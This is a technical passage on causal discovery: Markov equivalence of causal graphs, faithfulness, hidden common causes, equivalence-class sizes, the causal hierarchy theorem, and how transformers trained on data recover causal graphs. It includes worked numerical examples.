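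- none of its non-colliders is in Z, and
- each of its colliders is in Z or has a descendant in Z.

If no path between the two variables is active, the graph implies that they are independent given Z.

Colliders work the opposite way from other variables because learning the value of a common effect makes its independent causes dependent. For example, suppose b records whether two fair coin tosses match. Either toss alone gives no information about the other, but anyone who also knows b can work out one from the other.

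Two DAGs over the same variables are *Markov equivalent* if they imply the same conditional independences. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) instead defines them as equivalent when every positive distribution that factorises along one also factorises along the other. It cites a theorem by Dan Geiger and Judea Pearl that the two definitions agree.

### Chain, common cause and collider

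Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, explain equivalence with four graphs over three variables. The chain a → b → c has parameters P(a), P(b | a) and P(c | b). Since P(a) P(b | a) = P(b) P(a | b), these also determine the parameters of the common cause a ← b → c, and applying Bayes' rule again gives the parameters of the reversed chain a ← b ← c. Each of these three graphs implies that a and c are independent given b, and implies no other independence. The collider a → b ← c implies that a and c are independent when b is unknown, so it forms its own equivalence class.

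Bareinboim and colleagues compare a chain with its reverse, using variables that are noisy copies of one another. Let X be a fair coin, let Z copy X with an error 10% of the time, and let Y copy Z with an error 20% of the time. The reversed chain starts with Y as the fair coin and keeps the same error rate on each link. Aaphird graph makes Z the fair coin and the common cause of X and Y, again with the same error rates. All three graphs produce the same joint distribution, but the same intervention can have different effects in each.

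| Graph | P(Y=1) after setting X to 1 | P(Y=1) after setting Z to 1 | P(X=1) after setting Z to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Z → Y | 0.74 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| X ← Z ← Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| X ← Z → Y | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The collider X → Z ← Y cannot produce this distribution, because it would make X and Y independent, and here Y equals X 74% of the time.

### Verma and Pearl's criterion

Verma and Pearl show that two DAGs are Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same adjacencies and the same colliders with non-adjacent parents. Two variables are adjacent if an arrow joins them in either direction. Comparing these features avoids checking every possible independence, which would be slow in a large graph.

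The adjacencies must match because the independences determine them. Two adjacent variables stay connected whatever else is known, while two non-adjacent variables are independent given the direct causes of both. Now take two non-adjacent variables a and b that are both adjacent to c. If c is a collider between them, no set that makes a and b independent contains c; otherwise, every such set does. Verma and Pearl use these facts in a recovery procedure that searches for a set separating each pair of variables, joins the pairs that have none, and then uses the separating sets to find the colliders.

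If a collider's parents are adjacent, no set of variables separates them, so this test cannot reveal the collider. For example, three variables that are all adjacent can be connected by arrows in eight ways. Two form cycles, and the other six are Markov equivalent.

A *completed partially directed acyclic graph* (CPDAG) represents a class in one drawing. As Ejaz, Pan and colleagues define it in *Neural Causal Models Under Markov Equivalence*, a link has an arrowhead if every DAG in the class gives it the same direction, and is a plain line if the class contains both directions. The CPDAG for the chain is X − Z − Y. Its two lines can be directed in four ways, and the class consists of the three that do not make Z a collider.

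Some arrows are fixed without being part of any collider. Suppose rain and a garden hose each wet a pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. Rain and the hose are non-adjacent parents of the wet pavement, which fixes their two arrows. The third arrow must run from wet to slippery, because reversing it would create new colliders, such as rain → wet ← slippery. Observational data therefore determine this whole graph if there are no hidden causes. Other arrows are fixed because reversing them would create a cycle.

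Knowing the class can also be enough to answer some questions about interventions but not others. Ejaz and colleagues describe a drug-discovery problem in which the aim is to change the activity of a protein A by acting on two other proteins, X and Y. Suppose the data give the CPDAG Y − X − A. Acting on Y as well as X is redundant in every member of the class, because Y can affect A only through X. But acting on X changes A only if the edge between them points from X to A. Because the class leaves that direction open, Ejaz and colleagues' method computes the smallest and largest effects compatible with the class.

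### Matching the parameters

Markov equivalence is a relation between graphs, not between causal models with particular parameter values. By Verma and Pearl's definition, two graphs are equivalent if, for every choice of parameters for one, some choice for the other gives the same distribution. The two choices are usually different. For example, reversing the arrow in the survey model but keeping the parameter values gives P(Y=1) = 0.5, P(X=1 | Y=1) = 0.9 and P(X=1 | Y=0) = 0.3. Half of the people then sleep well instead of 60%, so the change is detectable in the data.

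The definition also assumes that the mechanisms are unrestricted, so the parameters can take any values needed for the match. Suppose the researchers always round their probabilities to one decimal place. The survey fits X → Y with 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3, but Y → X would need 0.75 and 0.125, so an investigator who knew about the rounding could identify the true direction. Some less artificial restrictions also determine the direction.

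The same matching works for continuous variables in linear models with normally distributed noise. *Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning*, by Deng, Bello and colleagues, uses these as its standard example of a non-identifiable model. Let X have variance 1, and let Y equal X plus independent noise of variance 1. The reverse model gives Y variance 2 and sets X to 0.5Y plus independent noise of variance 0.5. In both models, X has variance 1, Y has variance 2 and their covariance is 1. These values fully determine a joint normal distribution with mean zero, so both models give the same distribution.

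Researchers who want the 1/k ceiling to hold exactly should therefore plant the rival graphs with converted parameters, not freshly drawn ones.

### Faithfulness

A distribution is *faithful* to its graph if its only independences are those the graph implies. Without the faithfulness assumption, even an investigator with unlimited data can settle on the wrong equivalence class.

For example, let X be random with variance 1, and let

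$$Z = X + N_Z, \qquad Y = Z - X + N_Y,$$

where the two noise terms are independent and each has variance 1. X affects Y directly and also through Z, but the two effects cancel exactly, leaving Y = N_Z + N_Y. The data then show that X and Y are independent, but not when Z is known. These are the independences of the collider X → Z ← Y, and the collider fits perfectly with Z = X + 0.5Y plus noise of variance 0.5. An investigator who assumes faithfulness will choose the collider and conclude that changing Z has no effect on Y. In the true model, raising Z by 1 raises Y by 1.

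The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellations are rare. If the coefficient of X in the equation for Y can take any value, only −1 produces the cancellation. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) shows that in linear models with normal noise, the unfaithful parameters always satisfy polynomial equations and so form surfaces with zero volume in parameter space. Any prior with a density therefore gives them probability zero, according to *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012).

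Near-cancellations are a bigger problem because the region close to such a surface does have volume. With a coefficient of −0.98, the correlation between X and Y is about 0.014, which is smaller than the correlations of roughly 0.03 that chance typically produces in a sample of 1,000. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* therefore studies stronger assumptions that also exclude near-violations, by a margin the investigator sets in advance.

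Testbeds can violate faithfulness much more severely, because their designers often prefer simple deterministic rules. In *The Causal Description Gap*, Emadi (2026) considers n binary variables arranged in a tree, where the root is a fair coin and every other variable copies its parent. Whatever the tree, the variables are all 0 half the time and all 1 the other half. Yet setting a variable to 0 also sets its descendants to 0 and leaves the rest as they were, so every tree gives different results under intervention. There are $n^{n-1}$ such trees, or 9 for three variables and a billion for ten. The nine trees for three variables belong to three Markov equivalence classes of three graphs each, so the data do not even determine which variables are adjacent.

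Another of Emadi's families has a common root and two layers of m variables, with each possible arrow from the upper layer to the lower one either present or absent. Every variable again equals the root, whichever arrows are present. If the graph is drawn at random, no method that uses only observational data can recover the effects of interventions with probability above $2^{-m^2}$, however large the sample. For m = 3, there are seven variables and 512 possible graphs, so the 1/k ceiling is 1 in 512.

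Faithfulness also excludes graphs with unnecessary arrows. A DAG with an arrow between every pair of variables can fit any distribution, since some of its arrows can have zero strength. Deng and colleagues show that if a linear model with normal noise is faithful to its graph, the graphs that fit with the fewest arrows are exactly those in the true graph's Markov equivalence class.

### Hidden common causes

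All of this assumes that the data include every common cause of the variables. Kori and Russo list this assumption, called causal sufficiency, and faithfulness among the assumptions behind the usual Markov-equivalence limit. Without causal sufficiency, there are many more candidate graphs.

In the survey, a hidden variable, such as a demanding job that reduces both exercise and sleep, could produce the whole table without any arrow between X and Y. The campaign would then again leave 60% sleeping well. If there is also an arrow from exercise to sleep, the effect can take many values. Half the sample exercises anyway, and 90% of them sleep well, which contributes 0.45 to P(Y=1 | do(X=1)). The survey doesn't show how the other half would sleep if they exercised. Anywhere from none to all of them might sleep well, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) can be anything from 0.45 to 0.95, whereas without hidden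 causes it had to be 0.6 or 0.9.

One variable can affect another even when the two look unrelated in observational data. In an example by Bareinboim and colleagues, treatment and recovery are statistically independent in the observational data, and each occurs half the time, but giving everyone the treatment would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%. The treatment helps only a quarter of the patients, and a hidden factor prevents those patients from receiving it.

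Verma and Pearl draw a two-headed arrow, a ↔ b, for a hidden common cause. They note that if every graph that fits the data contains a → b, but b happens before a, the investigator can resolve the conflict by supposing that something unobserved causes both. They also prove that any DAG with hidden variables implies the same independences among its n observed variables as some DAG with fewer than n² variables in total. For a given n, there are therefore finitely many classes of models that imply the same independences among the observed variables. Desjardins (2013), in *On the Semi-Markov Equivalence of Causal Models*, points out that each class still contains infinitely many models.

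### How large the classes are

Without hidden causes, the largest Markov equivalence class of DAGs on n variables has n! members. These are the graphs in which every pair of variables is adjacent, one for each ordering of the variables. For ten variables, the class has 3,628,800 graphs.

Most classes are far smaller. The 25 DAGs on three variables form 11 classes, so the average class has about 2.3 members. If researchers draw one of the 25 at random, with parameters that reveal nothing about edge direction, an investigator has at most an 11/25 (44%) chance of naming the exact graph. In general, this ceiling equals the number of classes divided by the number of DAGs. A class with s of the N graphs contains the drawn graph with probability s/N, and the investigator can then identify it with probability at most 1/s, so each class contributes at most 1/N to the chance of success.

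Gillispie and Perlman (2001), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, counted the classes by computer for up to ten variables. The ratio of classes to DAGs seemed to level off near 0.267, and the most common class size was one. Schmid and Sly (2022), in *On the Number and Size of Markov Equivalence Classes of Random Directed Acyclic Graphs*, proved that the ratio converges to a positive constant. They cite simulations suggesting that, in the limit, classes contain about 3.94 DAGs on average and about one in 13.65 DAGs is the only member of its class.

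A DAG drawn uniformly at random tends to come from a larger-than-average class, because larger classes contain more DAGs. With three variables, the class of a randomly drawn DAG has 3.16 members on average. Schmid and Sly prove that this average also stays bounded as the number of variables grows. A random DAG has arrows between a large share of its pairs of variables, so most variables have several parents. Some of these parents are non-adjacent, and the resulting colliders fix the directions of nearly all the arrows. The number of arrows outside such colliders does not grow with the size of the graph.

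Real causal graphs probably have far fewer arrows than this. Jahn and colleagues therefore study random DAGs in which each possible arrow has a small probability p. They prove that as the number of variables n grows, the class of such a graph almost always has at least

$$2^{\,c\,(1/p)/\log^2(1/p)}$$

members, for some constant c > 0. The result covers values of p from 6/n up to values that shrink faster than 1/log n. If each variable has a fixed number of neighbours on average, 1/p is proportional to n, and the class grows almost exponentially with n.

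Jahn and colleagues' proof uses arrows that can be reversed independently. David Chickering showed in 1995 that reversing v → w keeps a graph in its class exactly when v and w have the same parents, apart from v itself. The simplest case is a v with no parents and a w whose only parent is v. Sparse graphs contain many such pairs. The proof uses a set of these arrows in which no two share a variable, so reversing one doesn't change the parents of the variables joined by the others. The m arrows in the set can point in $2^m$ combinations of directions, and all the resulting graphs are in the same class. For example, a graph of ten unrelated pairs like exercise and sleep, with an arrow joining each pair, belongs to a class of 1,024 graphs.

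This theorem describes growth and guarantees nothing about testbeds of ordinary size. The proof ensures a set of at least (1/p)/(16e⁵ log²(1/p)) arrows, which is less than one arrow until p falls to about 1 in 400,000. A graph that sparse needs more than two million variables for the theorem to apply. Sparse graphs can also have small classes. A chain of ten variables shares its class with only nine other graphs, one for each other choice of starting variable. Researchers with a small testbed can count the graphs in the same class as the one they planted.

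Jahn and colleagues prove two more lower bounds, both for graphs drawn uniformly at random:

| Type of graph | Expected size of class | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed graphs (arrows plus two-headed arrows) | at least $2^{cn^2}$ | which variables are adjacent |
| Graphs that may contain cycles | at least $2^{cn}$ | the direction of each cycle |

In the mixed graph v₁ → v₂ → v₃ with a two-headed arrow between v₂ and v₃, adding a direct arrow v₁ → v₃ changes none of the implied independences, because v₁ and v₃ already have an active path between them whether or not v₂ is conditioned on. Without conditioning on v₂, the path v₁ → v₂ → v₃ is active. Conditioning on v₂ activates the path v₁ → v₂ ↔ v₃, because v₂ is a collider on it. A random mixed graph contains on the order of n² places where such an arrow can be added or removed independently of the others.

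Reversing a cycle in a causal graph preserves all the implied independences if each outside arrow that points into the cycle is moved back to the previous variable on the original cycle. A random graph of this kind has roughly n/12 separate three-variable cycles, and each can run in either direction.

The bound for mixed graphs is based on the number of graphs that imply the same independences, but a graph with hidden common causes can also restrict the distribution in other ways. Suppose v₂ is always 0 and v₃ always equals v₁. Only the graph with the direct arrow v₁ → v₃ can produce this, since v₁ has no other way to affect v₃. Data can therefore sometimes distinguish two Markov equivalent mixed graphs, so the 1/k ceiling does not follow from the size of the class alone.

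### The causal hierarchy theorem

The collider is the only graph in its Markov equivalence class, so observational data can sometimes settle every question about interventions, but only under assumptions such as faithfulness and the absence of hidden common causes. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a theorem about what happens without such assumptions.

The theorem concerns *structural causal models*, in which an equation sets each variable from its direct causes and some random background factors. Different variables may share background factors, so hidden common causes are allowed. Such a model answers questions at three levels:

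- *association*, such as how well people who exercise sleep;
- *intervention*, such as how well people would sleep if everyone exercised;
- *counterfactuals*, such as whether a particular person who exercised and slept well would have slept badly without exercising.

The *causal hierarchy theorem* states that, for all models except a set of measure zero, the answers at one level do not determine the answers at the next.

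For every structural causal model, without exception, a second model has the same observational distribution but different effects of interventions. If some variables in the true model affect others, the second model can have a single hidden factor that sets all the variables, with no arrows between them. If no variable affects another, the second model contains an effect that never appears in the observational data, as in the example of the treatment withheld from the patients it would help. The result also applies to the collider, because a hidden factor could produce the same data even if neither parent had any effect.

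Similarly, experiments can fail to determine what would have happened to the same person under a different treatment. Suppose doctors assign a treatment by coin toss, and half the patients in each group survive. In one model, the treatment does nothing. In another, it saves half the patients and kills the other half. Both models predict the same result for every experiment on these variables. But if a patient took the treatment and died, the first model implies that the patient would have died without it too, while the second implies that the patient would have survived.

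Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a version of the causal hierarchy theorem for the gap between experimental results and counterfactuals, and it also applies to infinitely many variables. They show that no statistical test could verify an assumption strong enough to yield counterfactuals from experimental results in general, even if the investigator knows the time order of the variables.

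Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference is still possible under their theorem, which shows that observational data need to be combined with assumptions. Emadi calculates how much information is still missing under some of these assumptions, measured as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that can compute the effects of all interventions from the observational distribution. If the graph is known, the background factors are independent and every combination of values has positive probability, the program needs only a fixed number of bits, however many variables there are. If the graph is unknown but the distribution is faithful, the program for n variables may need about log₂(n!) bits, enough to specify one ordering of the variables. For ten variables, that is about 22 bits. For the exercise survey, it is one bit, which gives the direction of the arrow. With hidden common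 causes, the program's length can grow in proportion to n even when the graph is known, including which variables share a hidden cause.

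## Assumptions and data that settle the direction of causal arrows

The exercise survey leaves only the direction of its arrow undetermined. That direction can come from a known order of the variables, an intervention, restrictions on the noise, or prior knowledge of the mechanisms (the equations or probabilities that link variables to their direct causes). A transformer that recovers a causal graph also has to get its directions from one of these sources, and papers that report such recoveries don't always make clear which one.

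### A known order or one experiment

Suppose the survey asked about exercise in one week and sleep in the next. Even if the answers were the same as before, the dates would rule out Y → X, because sleep can't affect the previous week's exercise.

A complete order does the same for any number of variables, if there are no hidden common causes and the distribution is faithful. The data determine which variables are adjacent, and the order gives each link a direction. If the links are X − Z − Y, the order X, Z, Y gives the chain and the order Z, X, Y gives the common cause. The order doesn't rule out a hidden cause such as the demanding job.

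Suppose nobody recorded the dates, but researchers get 20 randomly chosen people to exercise. They should expect 18 good sleepers if the graph is X → Y and 12 if it is Y → X. If X → Y is correct, each person provides 0.33 bits of evidence for it on average, so data from 20 people would favour it by roughly 90 to 1. Random choice also removes any link between exercise and a demanding job, so a rise to 18 shows that exercise affects sleep even if hidden causes exist. A result of 12 is less informative, since it fits both Y → X and a hidden common cause.

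With three variables, what researchers learn depends on which one they set. In the earlier example of noisy copies, setting Z gives a different result in each of the three equivalent graphs, but setting X shows only whether X comes first. If neither of the other variables changes when X is set, the reversed chain and the common cause both remain possible.

Training on such data helps a model only if the interventional rows are marked as interventional. Otherwise, the survey and experimental rows together form a single joint distribution of X and Y, which a graph with either arrow direction can fit. Marking the rows makes the two graphs predict different training data, and the 1/k ceiling no longer applies to them.

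### Noise that fits one direction only

A linear model with normal noise fits a pair of variables equally well in both directions, but this isn't true for most other kinds of noise. Let X be uniform between −1 and 1, and let Y = X + N, where N is independent of X and has the same distribution. The best linear prediction of X from Y is 0.5Y, and the error, X − 0.5Y, is uncorrelated with Y but still depends on it. When Y is 2, both X and N must be 1, so the error is exactly 0. When Y is 0, the error can be anything from −1 to 1. A reversed linear model would need noise with the same distribution at every value of Y, so no such model fits these variables.

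Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers*, list three classes of model in which an asymmetry of this kind identifies the arrow, with rare exceptions in the two nonlinear classes:

- linear models with non-normal noise, known as LiNGAM;
- nonlinear additive noise models, Y = f(X) + N;
- post-nonlinear models, Y = g(f(X) + N), where g is an invertible distortion such as cubing.

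Linear models with normal noise also become identifiable if all the noise terms have the same variance. In the earlier example, X and the noise in Y both had variance 1, while the reversed model needed variances of 2 and 0.5.

The investigator has to know which class applies, because a model from one class can match a model from another. Montagna and colleagues adapt an example in which X and N both have the Gumbel distribution, with density exp(−x − e⁻ˣ), and

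$$Y = -X + N.$$

No linear model fits this pair in the other direction. But a nonlinear additive noise model does:

$$X = \log(1+e^{-Y}) + \tilde N,$$

where Y has a logistic distribution and Ñ has density exp(−2n − e⁻ⁿ). At X = Y = 0, for instance, the forward model gives a joint density of 0.368 × 0.368 = 0.135, and the backward model gives 0.25 × 0.541 = 0.135. Someone who knows that the mechanism is linear can name the cause, while someone who knows only that the noise is additive can't. Montagna and colleagues consider such coincidences rather artificial, since the additive noise models that fit both ways are a negligible fraction of the whole class.

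### Known mechanisms

An investigator who knows the mechanism linking two variables can use it to tell cause from effect, but only if the mechanism looks different in reverse. Suppose three symbols are arranged in a circle, and an effect is known to be one step clockwise from its cause with probability 0.8 and equal to it otherwise. If Y is usually one step clockwise from X, then X is the cause. Without the known rule, either arrow could fit the same data. If effects instead copy their causes with probability 0.8 and otherwise take either of the other symbols at random, and the cause is uniformly distributed, then swapping cause and effect leaves the distribution unchanged, so knowing the rule does not settle the direction.

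An investigator may also have a vaguer prior over mechanisms, knowing only how often each kind of model occurs. If a forward and a backward model then fit the data equally well, the probability of each arrow equals the prior probability of its model.

### A transformer trained to output graphs

Montagna and colleagues tested whether a neural network can do without such assumptions. They used CSIvA, a transformer that learns from many datasets, each labelled with its true graph, and then outputs a graph for a new dataset. In the testbeds discussed so far, by contrast, the network receives data from the generator but never the generator itself. In 2015, David Lopez-Paz and colleagues had argued that learning from labelled examples would greatly reduce the need to craft identifiability conditions in advance.

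In theory, a network of this kind with enough training outputs the probability of each graph given the data, under the assumption that the new dataset came from the same mixture of models as the training examples. Researchers therefore set the prior when they choose those examples.

Each dataset had two variables with an arrow between them. Montagna and colleagues usually trained a network on 15,000 datasets of 1,500 observations each. They trained each version of the network three times and tested it on 1,500 new datasets. Guessing gives an error rate of 0.5.

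| Training data | Test data | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| one class of models | same class | near 0 in most cases |
| one type of mechanism | a different type | about 0.5 |
| both directions of the Gumbel example, half each | same mixture | about 0.5 |
| linear and nonlinear mechanisms, normal noise | linear mechanisms, normal noise | about 0.5 |
| linear mechanisms, normal noise | several identifiable classes | about 0.5 |
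| two or three types of mechanism | linear or nonlinear mechanisms | about 0.2 |
| six kinds of noise | same kinds | below 0.1, with some exceptions near 0.2 |

The Gumbel experiment most clearly separates the effect of the prior from that of the data. Two networks, one trained only on the linear version and one only on the nonlinear version, each identified the cause correctly in new data from the version they trained on. The two versions have the same distribution, so the networks give opposite answers on the same data. Each is right only because its test data come from the model it trained on. When the training data contained both versions equally, the network did no better than chance, which is the 1/k ceiling for two candidates.

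The network trained only on linear models with normal noise fails for a different reason. The test data were enough to determine the arrow's direction, but the network could not have learned how to infer it from its training data. Its errors are therefore not evidence that the test models were unidentifiable.

Networks that had never seen linear or nonlinear data in training had an error of about 0.5 on the missing type. Adding that type to the training mix, with the total still at 15,000 datasets, cut the error to about 0.2. With 15,000 datasets of each type, a single network did about as well as the specialised ones. A network trained on many mechanisms and kinds of noise also matched or beat several standard algorithms on real data, including 102 cause–effect pairs from the Tübingen collection, though Montagna and colleagues advise caution about this result. A broad prior is more likely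 to include something close to the true model, but the inferred direction still depends on both the prior and the data. All the experiments used one architecture and two variables.

### Variances that reveal the order

Before training, Montagna and colleagues rescaled each variable so that the variances could not be used as a shortcut to the causal order. In the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄, if X₁ has variance 1 and each later variable equals the previous one plus independent noise of variance 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, increasing in causal order. If each later variable is twice the previous one plus the same noise, they are 1, 5, 21 and 85.

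*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* called this pattern varsortability and argued that it explained much of the success of some structure-learning algorithms on simulated data. Equal noise variance is a legitimate identifying assumption if there is reason to believe it. In simulations, however, it is often just a default setting, and the variances of real measurements depend on their units. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies a variance by 10,000 without changing the causal graph.

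For two variables in a linear model with normal noise, rescaling both to variance 1 removes the clue to the direction, because only their correlation is left and it is the same both ways. This is why an error of 0.5 is the right result in that part of the table. In longer chains, a clue remains after rescaling. In the chain with variances 1 to 4, the correlations between neighbours rise along the arrows, from 0.71 to 0.82 to 0.87, so an investigator who knows the simulator's defaults can infer the direction from them.

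More recent benchmark work includes controls for this problem. In *TabCausal*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network similar in purpose to CSIvA on a wide range of simulated models. They then compared algorithms on 100 scenarios with named variables from ten subject areas, once with observational data alone and once with interventions added. One control put the variables in random order, then used regression to choose each one's parents. With observational data, it had an average F1 score of 0.21 for finding the arrows, while NOTEARS, an algorithm that finds graphs by continuous optimisation, scored 0.20. That low score is consistent with NOTEARS having relied on variances in earlier benchmarks, but a mismatch between its linear model and these scenarios could also explain it.

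Interventions greatly improved the results of some methods but not others. The F1 score of GIES, which searches for the best-scoring graph, rose from 0.70 to 0.88, and its average number of wrong conclusions about the effects of interventions fell from 27.6 to 4.0. Li and colleagues' network came second to GIES on F1 without interventions and first with them. But two other methods, IGSP and SEA, had lower F1 scores with interventions, so an algorithm may not correctly use data that could settle an arrow's direction. Li and colleagues don't claim that their network can find a unique graph from arbitrary observational data. Without interventions, it relies on the prior in its training examples.

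### Attention that can only look back

Other studies train a transformer on sequences and look for the causal graph in its attention weights. At each position, an attention head takes a weighted average of information from other positions. In transformers that predict the next symbol, a mask sets the weights on later positions to zero.

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) uses sequences whose positions are connected by a fixed hidden graph. Each position has at most one parent, which always comes earlier. For every new sequence, the generator draws new transition probabilities π and uses them for all the arrows. If position 5 has parent 3, for example, π and the symbol at position 3 determine the probabilities for the symbol at position 5. A position without a parent gets its symbol from the long-run distribution of π. The last symbol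 is random, and the network must predict what π would produce after it. To do this well, it has to find the parent–child pairs in the sequence and count which child symbols follow which parent symbols.

Nichani and colleagues prove that gradient descent on a simplified two-layer transformer solves this task. The simplified network keeps most of its weights at zero and trains its two layers one after the other, using the exact expected loss. By the end, each position that has a parent puts a weight of at least 1 − O(1/T) on it, where T is the length of the sequence, and the loss approaches its minimum as sequences get longer. The trained network also predicts well for new transition probabilities unlike those in training, as long as none is too close to zero. The proof makes several assumptions:

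- every transition has at least some minimum probability;
- a parent's symbol has a noticeable influence on its child's;
- the distribution of π treats all symbols alike, with each transition equally likely on average;
- a fixed share of positions have parents, and no tree in the graph has too many end points for the length of the sequence.

Experiments without the simplified weights, on sequences of 20 positions and ten symbols, gave the same pattern.

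The proof works because the gradient measures dependence between positions. Suppose a chain has two symbols, 0 and 1, where 0 changes to 1 with probability 0.2 and 1 changes to 0 with probability 0.4. For a position in the middle of the chain, the quantity that drives the gradient is 0.16 for its parent and 0.064 for its grandparent, so attention to the parent grows faster. The same formula gives 0.16 for the position's child, so only the mask prevents the network from attending to the child as strongly as to the parent.

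In this example, reversing the whole chain fits the data equally well. The long-run probabilities of 0 and 1 are 2/3 and 1/3, so the pairs 01 and 10 each have probability 0.133, and a chain that runs from the last position to the first with the same π gives every sequence the same probability as the original chain does. The data therefore determine the links, but their directions come from the assumption that arrows run forwards. With three or more symbols, the final prediction could provide some evidence about direction, because it always follows π forwards, but the proof doesn't use it. Nichani and colleagues describe the underlying method as the special case of the Chow–Liu algorithm in which the order is known in advance. That algorithm finds the tree with the most mutual information between neighbours.

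### Several parents

*Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to graphs in which each position has either no parents or exactly K parents, all earlier. The model has one attention layer with K heads, one for each parent. If every head maximises ordinary mutual information, they all attend to the same parent. Each head therefore has its own score, based on how the symbol at its parent affects the child when the other parents are averaged out. These average effects must differ between parents.

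Gradient ascent on these scores provably converges in a number of steps that grows roughly as T² log T and also grows as the gap between the best and second-best candidate shrinks. Errors in the estimated scores must be less than a quarter of that gap. For one version of the score, based on KL divergence, each head provably ends up with nearly all its weight on the correct parent. In an experiment with ten positions and two parents each, the attention weights matched the true graph.

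The transformer does little to identify the parents here. In the simplified network, the attention weights don't depend on the symbols in a sequence. The data enter only through scores computed beforehand, and training consists of finding the largest allowed entry in each row of a table. The known order restricts candidate parents to earlier positions, and knowing or accurately estimating each parent's average effect makes it possible to distinguish one parent from another. The theorem also has little bearing on ordinary language models, which minimise next-symbol loss instead of this objective. Nichani and colleagues have better evidence for that case, though no proof. When trained on prediction alone, their networks learned to use a separate head for each of two or three parents.

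### Graphs that change with the prompt

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context*, keep the transition probabilities π fixed throughout training and vary the graph, rather than the reverse. Each prompt has a new graph, in which the parent of each position is equally likely to be any earlier position. With ten positions there are 362,880 possible graphs. The prompt contains L example sequences from the same graph, followed by a sequence to predict.

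An ideal investigator who knows π can calculate the probability that position h′ is the parent of position h:

$$P(h' \text{ is the parent of } h) \;\propto\; \prod_{l=1}^{L} \pi\big(x_h^{(l)} \mid x_{h'}^{(l)}\big).$$

Suppose π copies one of two symbols with probability 0.8, and position 3 matches position 1 in all three examples but matches position 2 in only one. The products are 0.8³ = 0.512 for position 1 and 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.032 for position 2, so position 1 is the parent with probability 94%.

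Wei and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can carry out this calculation. The first layer collects the symbols at the same position in all the examples, and the second layer's attention weights become the parent probabilities. They also prove that the true parent's probability approaches 1 as L grows, provided no transition or symbol is too rare and each position depends on its parent. Trained networks came close to the ideal calculation, and their weights closely matched log π after a correction for differences that don't affect the output.

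For continuous variables in a linear system with normal noise, the ideal calculation includes the squared length of each candidate parent, which this kind of network can't represent. The network still performed close to ideal with about 20 examples, but clearly worse with only a few.

The formula compares only earlier positions, so the order again determines the direction of each arrow. If later positions were allowed, the formula would rate a child of position 3 as highly as position 3's parent under the example's copying rule. Knowing π makes it easier to choose among the earlier positions, and the network can learn π because π stays fixed throughout training.

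### Forecasting from past values

In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) apply a similar idea to several variables recorded over time. They train a transformer to forecast all the variables from their recent past, then measure how sensitive each forecast is to each past value. If Y today equals 0.8 times yesterday's X plus normal noise, the expected squared slope of Y's forecast is 0.64 for yesterday's X and 0 for yesterday's Y, so only X gets an arrow to Y.

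They prove that a past value is a direct cause exactly when the full predictive distribution is sensitive to it, under four assumptions:

- no hidden variable creates a false dependence between a variable and something that isn't its cause;
- causes never act within the same time step;
- the recorded past is long enough to include every direct cause;
- the distribution is faithful.

Wang and colleagues use gradient-based relevance scores to find causal arrows because attention weights in deep networks often don't match how much an input affects the output. In simulations, the method found the true arrows about as well as established algorithms or better.

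Wang and colleagues' method uses time order to determine the direction of each arrow, and it also relies heavily on the assumption that there are no hidden causes. A falling barometer predicts rain a few hours later, but moving its needle by hand doesn't bring rain. If the dataset includes barometer readings and rainfall but not air pressure, a perfect forecaster's predictions will depend on the barometer, and the method will draw a false arrow from the barometer to rain. The method also can't determine the direction of an arrow between exercise and sleep if the data record both only once a day and one affects the other on the same day. The paper's title overstates the transformer's role, since Wang and colleagues point out that any model that fits the predictive distribution would work.

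### A common cause in shuffled sequences

In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) remove symbol order as a clue to causal direction. Their generator has a parent X, which is + or − with equal probability, and two children, Y₁ and Y₂, which each copy X with probability p. It writes the three values as three symbols in random order. The parent is hidden only until its symbol appears, which may be before, between or after those of its children. There are three such systems, called contexts, with p = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, each with its own six symbols.

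The experiment used 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each, 15 for each choice of a held-out context. In that context, the network never had to predict the parent after seeing both children, and it couldn't attend to the parent's symbol in those cases. The experiment tested whether the network would still combine the children's evidence correctly. For p = 0.8, one + child makes a + parent four times as likely as a − parent, and two make it 16 times as likely.

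The networks generalised, but imperfectly. They correctly treated the missing symbol as the parent's and gave one child's evidence the right weight. In the held-out context, two agreeing children strengthened the prediction, but less than they should have. The predictions diverged from the correct probabilities about ten times as much in the held-out cases as overall, but still far less than a random baseline did.

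Mohammadpour and Franke also found a direction in the activations that recorded whether the children favoured + or −. A later normalisation step strengthened this signal when there were two children instead of one. When they shifted the activations along this direction after one child, the predictions for the parent and the other child changed together, roughly as Bayes' rule requires. With p = 0.8, for example, a model that gives the parent an 80% chance of being + should give the unseen child a 68% chance of being +.

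None of this shows that X is the common cause, because a chain from Y₁ through X to Y₂, or from Y₂ through X to Y₁, gives every triplet the same probability, as with the earlier noisy copies. The collider doesn't fit. A hidden cause can also replace one of the two arrows if the other still points away from X. If researchers plant the common cause and the two chains equally often, the 1/k ceiling is one in three.

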